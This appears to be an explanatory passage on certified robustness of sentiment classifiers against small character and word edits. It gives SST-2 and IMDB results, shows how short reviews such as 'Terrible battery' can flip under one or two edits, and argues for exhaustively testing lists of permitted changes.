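| | SST-2, one edit | SST-2, two edits | IMDB, one edit | IMDB, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Accuracy under attack | 45.3 | 26.1 | 61.2 | 52.2 |
| Certified accuracy | 18.7 | 1.8 | 28.7 | 6.8 |

The certified figures are much lower than the true ones. When a program tried every possible single edit, 45.2% of the SST-2 sentences kept their correct label, so the proof missed more than half of the safe sentences. However, the proof is faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per sentence instead of 2.3 seconds.

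A certified accuracy of 18.7% is also less useful than it sounds. A program that gives every sentence the same label is immune to all edits, and it would correctly label 55.7% of the SST-2 sentences in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' validation set. On those sentences, ordinary training gave the same kind of network a clean accuracy of 86.1% and a certified accuracy of zero. Limiting G lowered clean accuracy to 65.6%.

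The method does not yet cover BERT or large language models. Their tokenizers can turn one changed character into several new tokens, and their standard design has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### What a guarantee means in six words

Guaranteeing that a classifier's label will survive one or two arbitrary edits is harmless in a long review, where such a small change rarely reverses the opinion. In a short review, the guarantee can force the classifier to be wrong. "Terrible battery" and "Great battery" differ by one word, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot guarantee either label against a one-word edit.

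The battery review is slightly further from a review with the opposite label, since it takes three word replacements to turn it into "Great battery, lasts for two days". A classifier that labels both versions correctly could guarantee that neither label changes after one word edit. It couldn't guarantee this for two edits to each, because some version in between would then have to be both positive and negative.

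Character edits are less likely than word substitutions to change a review's meaning, but they can still reverse a short one. Deleting two characters turns "I can't recommend it" into "I can recommend it", which changes the correct label. A classifier guaranteed to keep the same label after any two character edits would therefore get one of these reviews wrong.

Guarantees for short reviews are more useful if they cover a list of changes that people have checked. It is also easy to test every combination of those changes in a short review. With eight permitted synonyms for each of its six words, the battery review has 9⁶ = 531,441 versions, compared with 10³¹ for the median film review. If the list allows only three versions of "Terrible" and two of "died", the battery review has six versions.

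A program can test all 5,325 single-character edits that Charmer's method allows in the battery review. This works with any classifier, including BERT, and gives an exact answer instead of a cautious bound. A tester can also exclude edits that change the meaning, such as "did" for "died", which a limit on edit distance alone would allow. Testing every pair is practical only with a much shorter list of edits.
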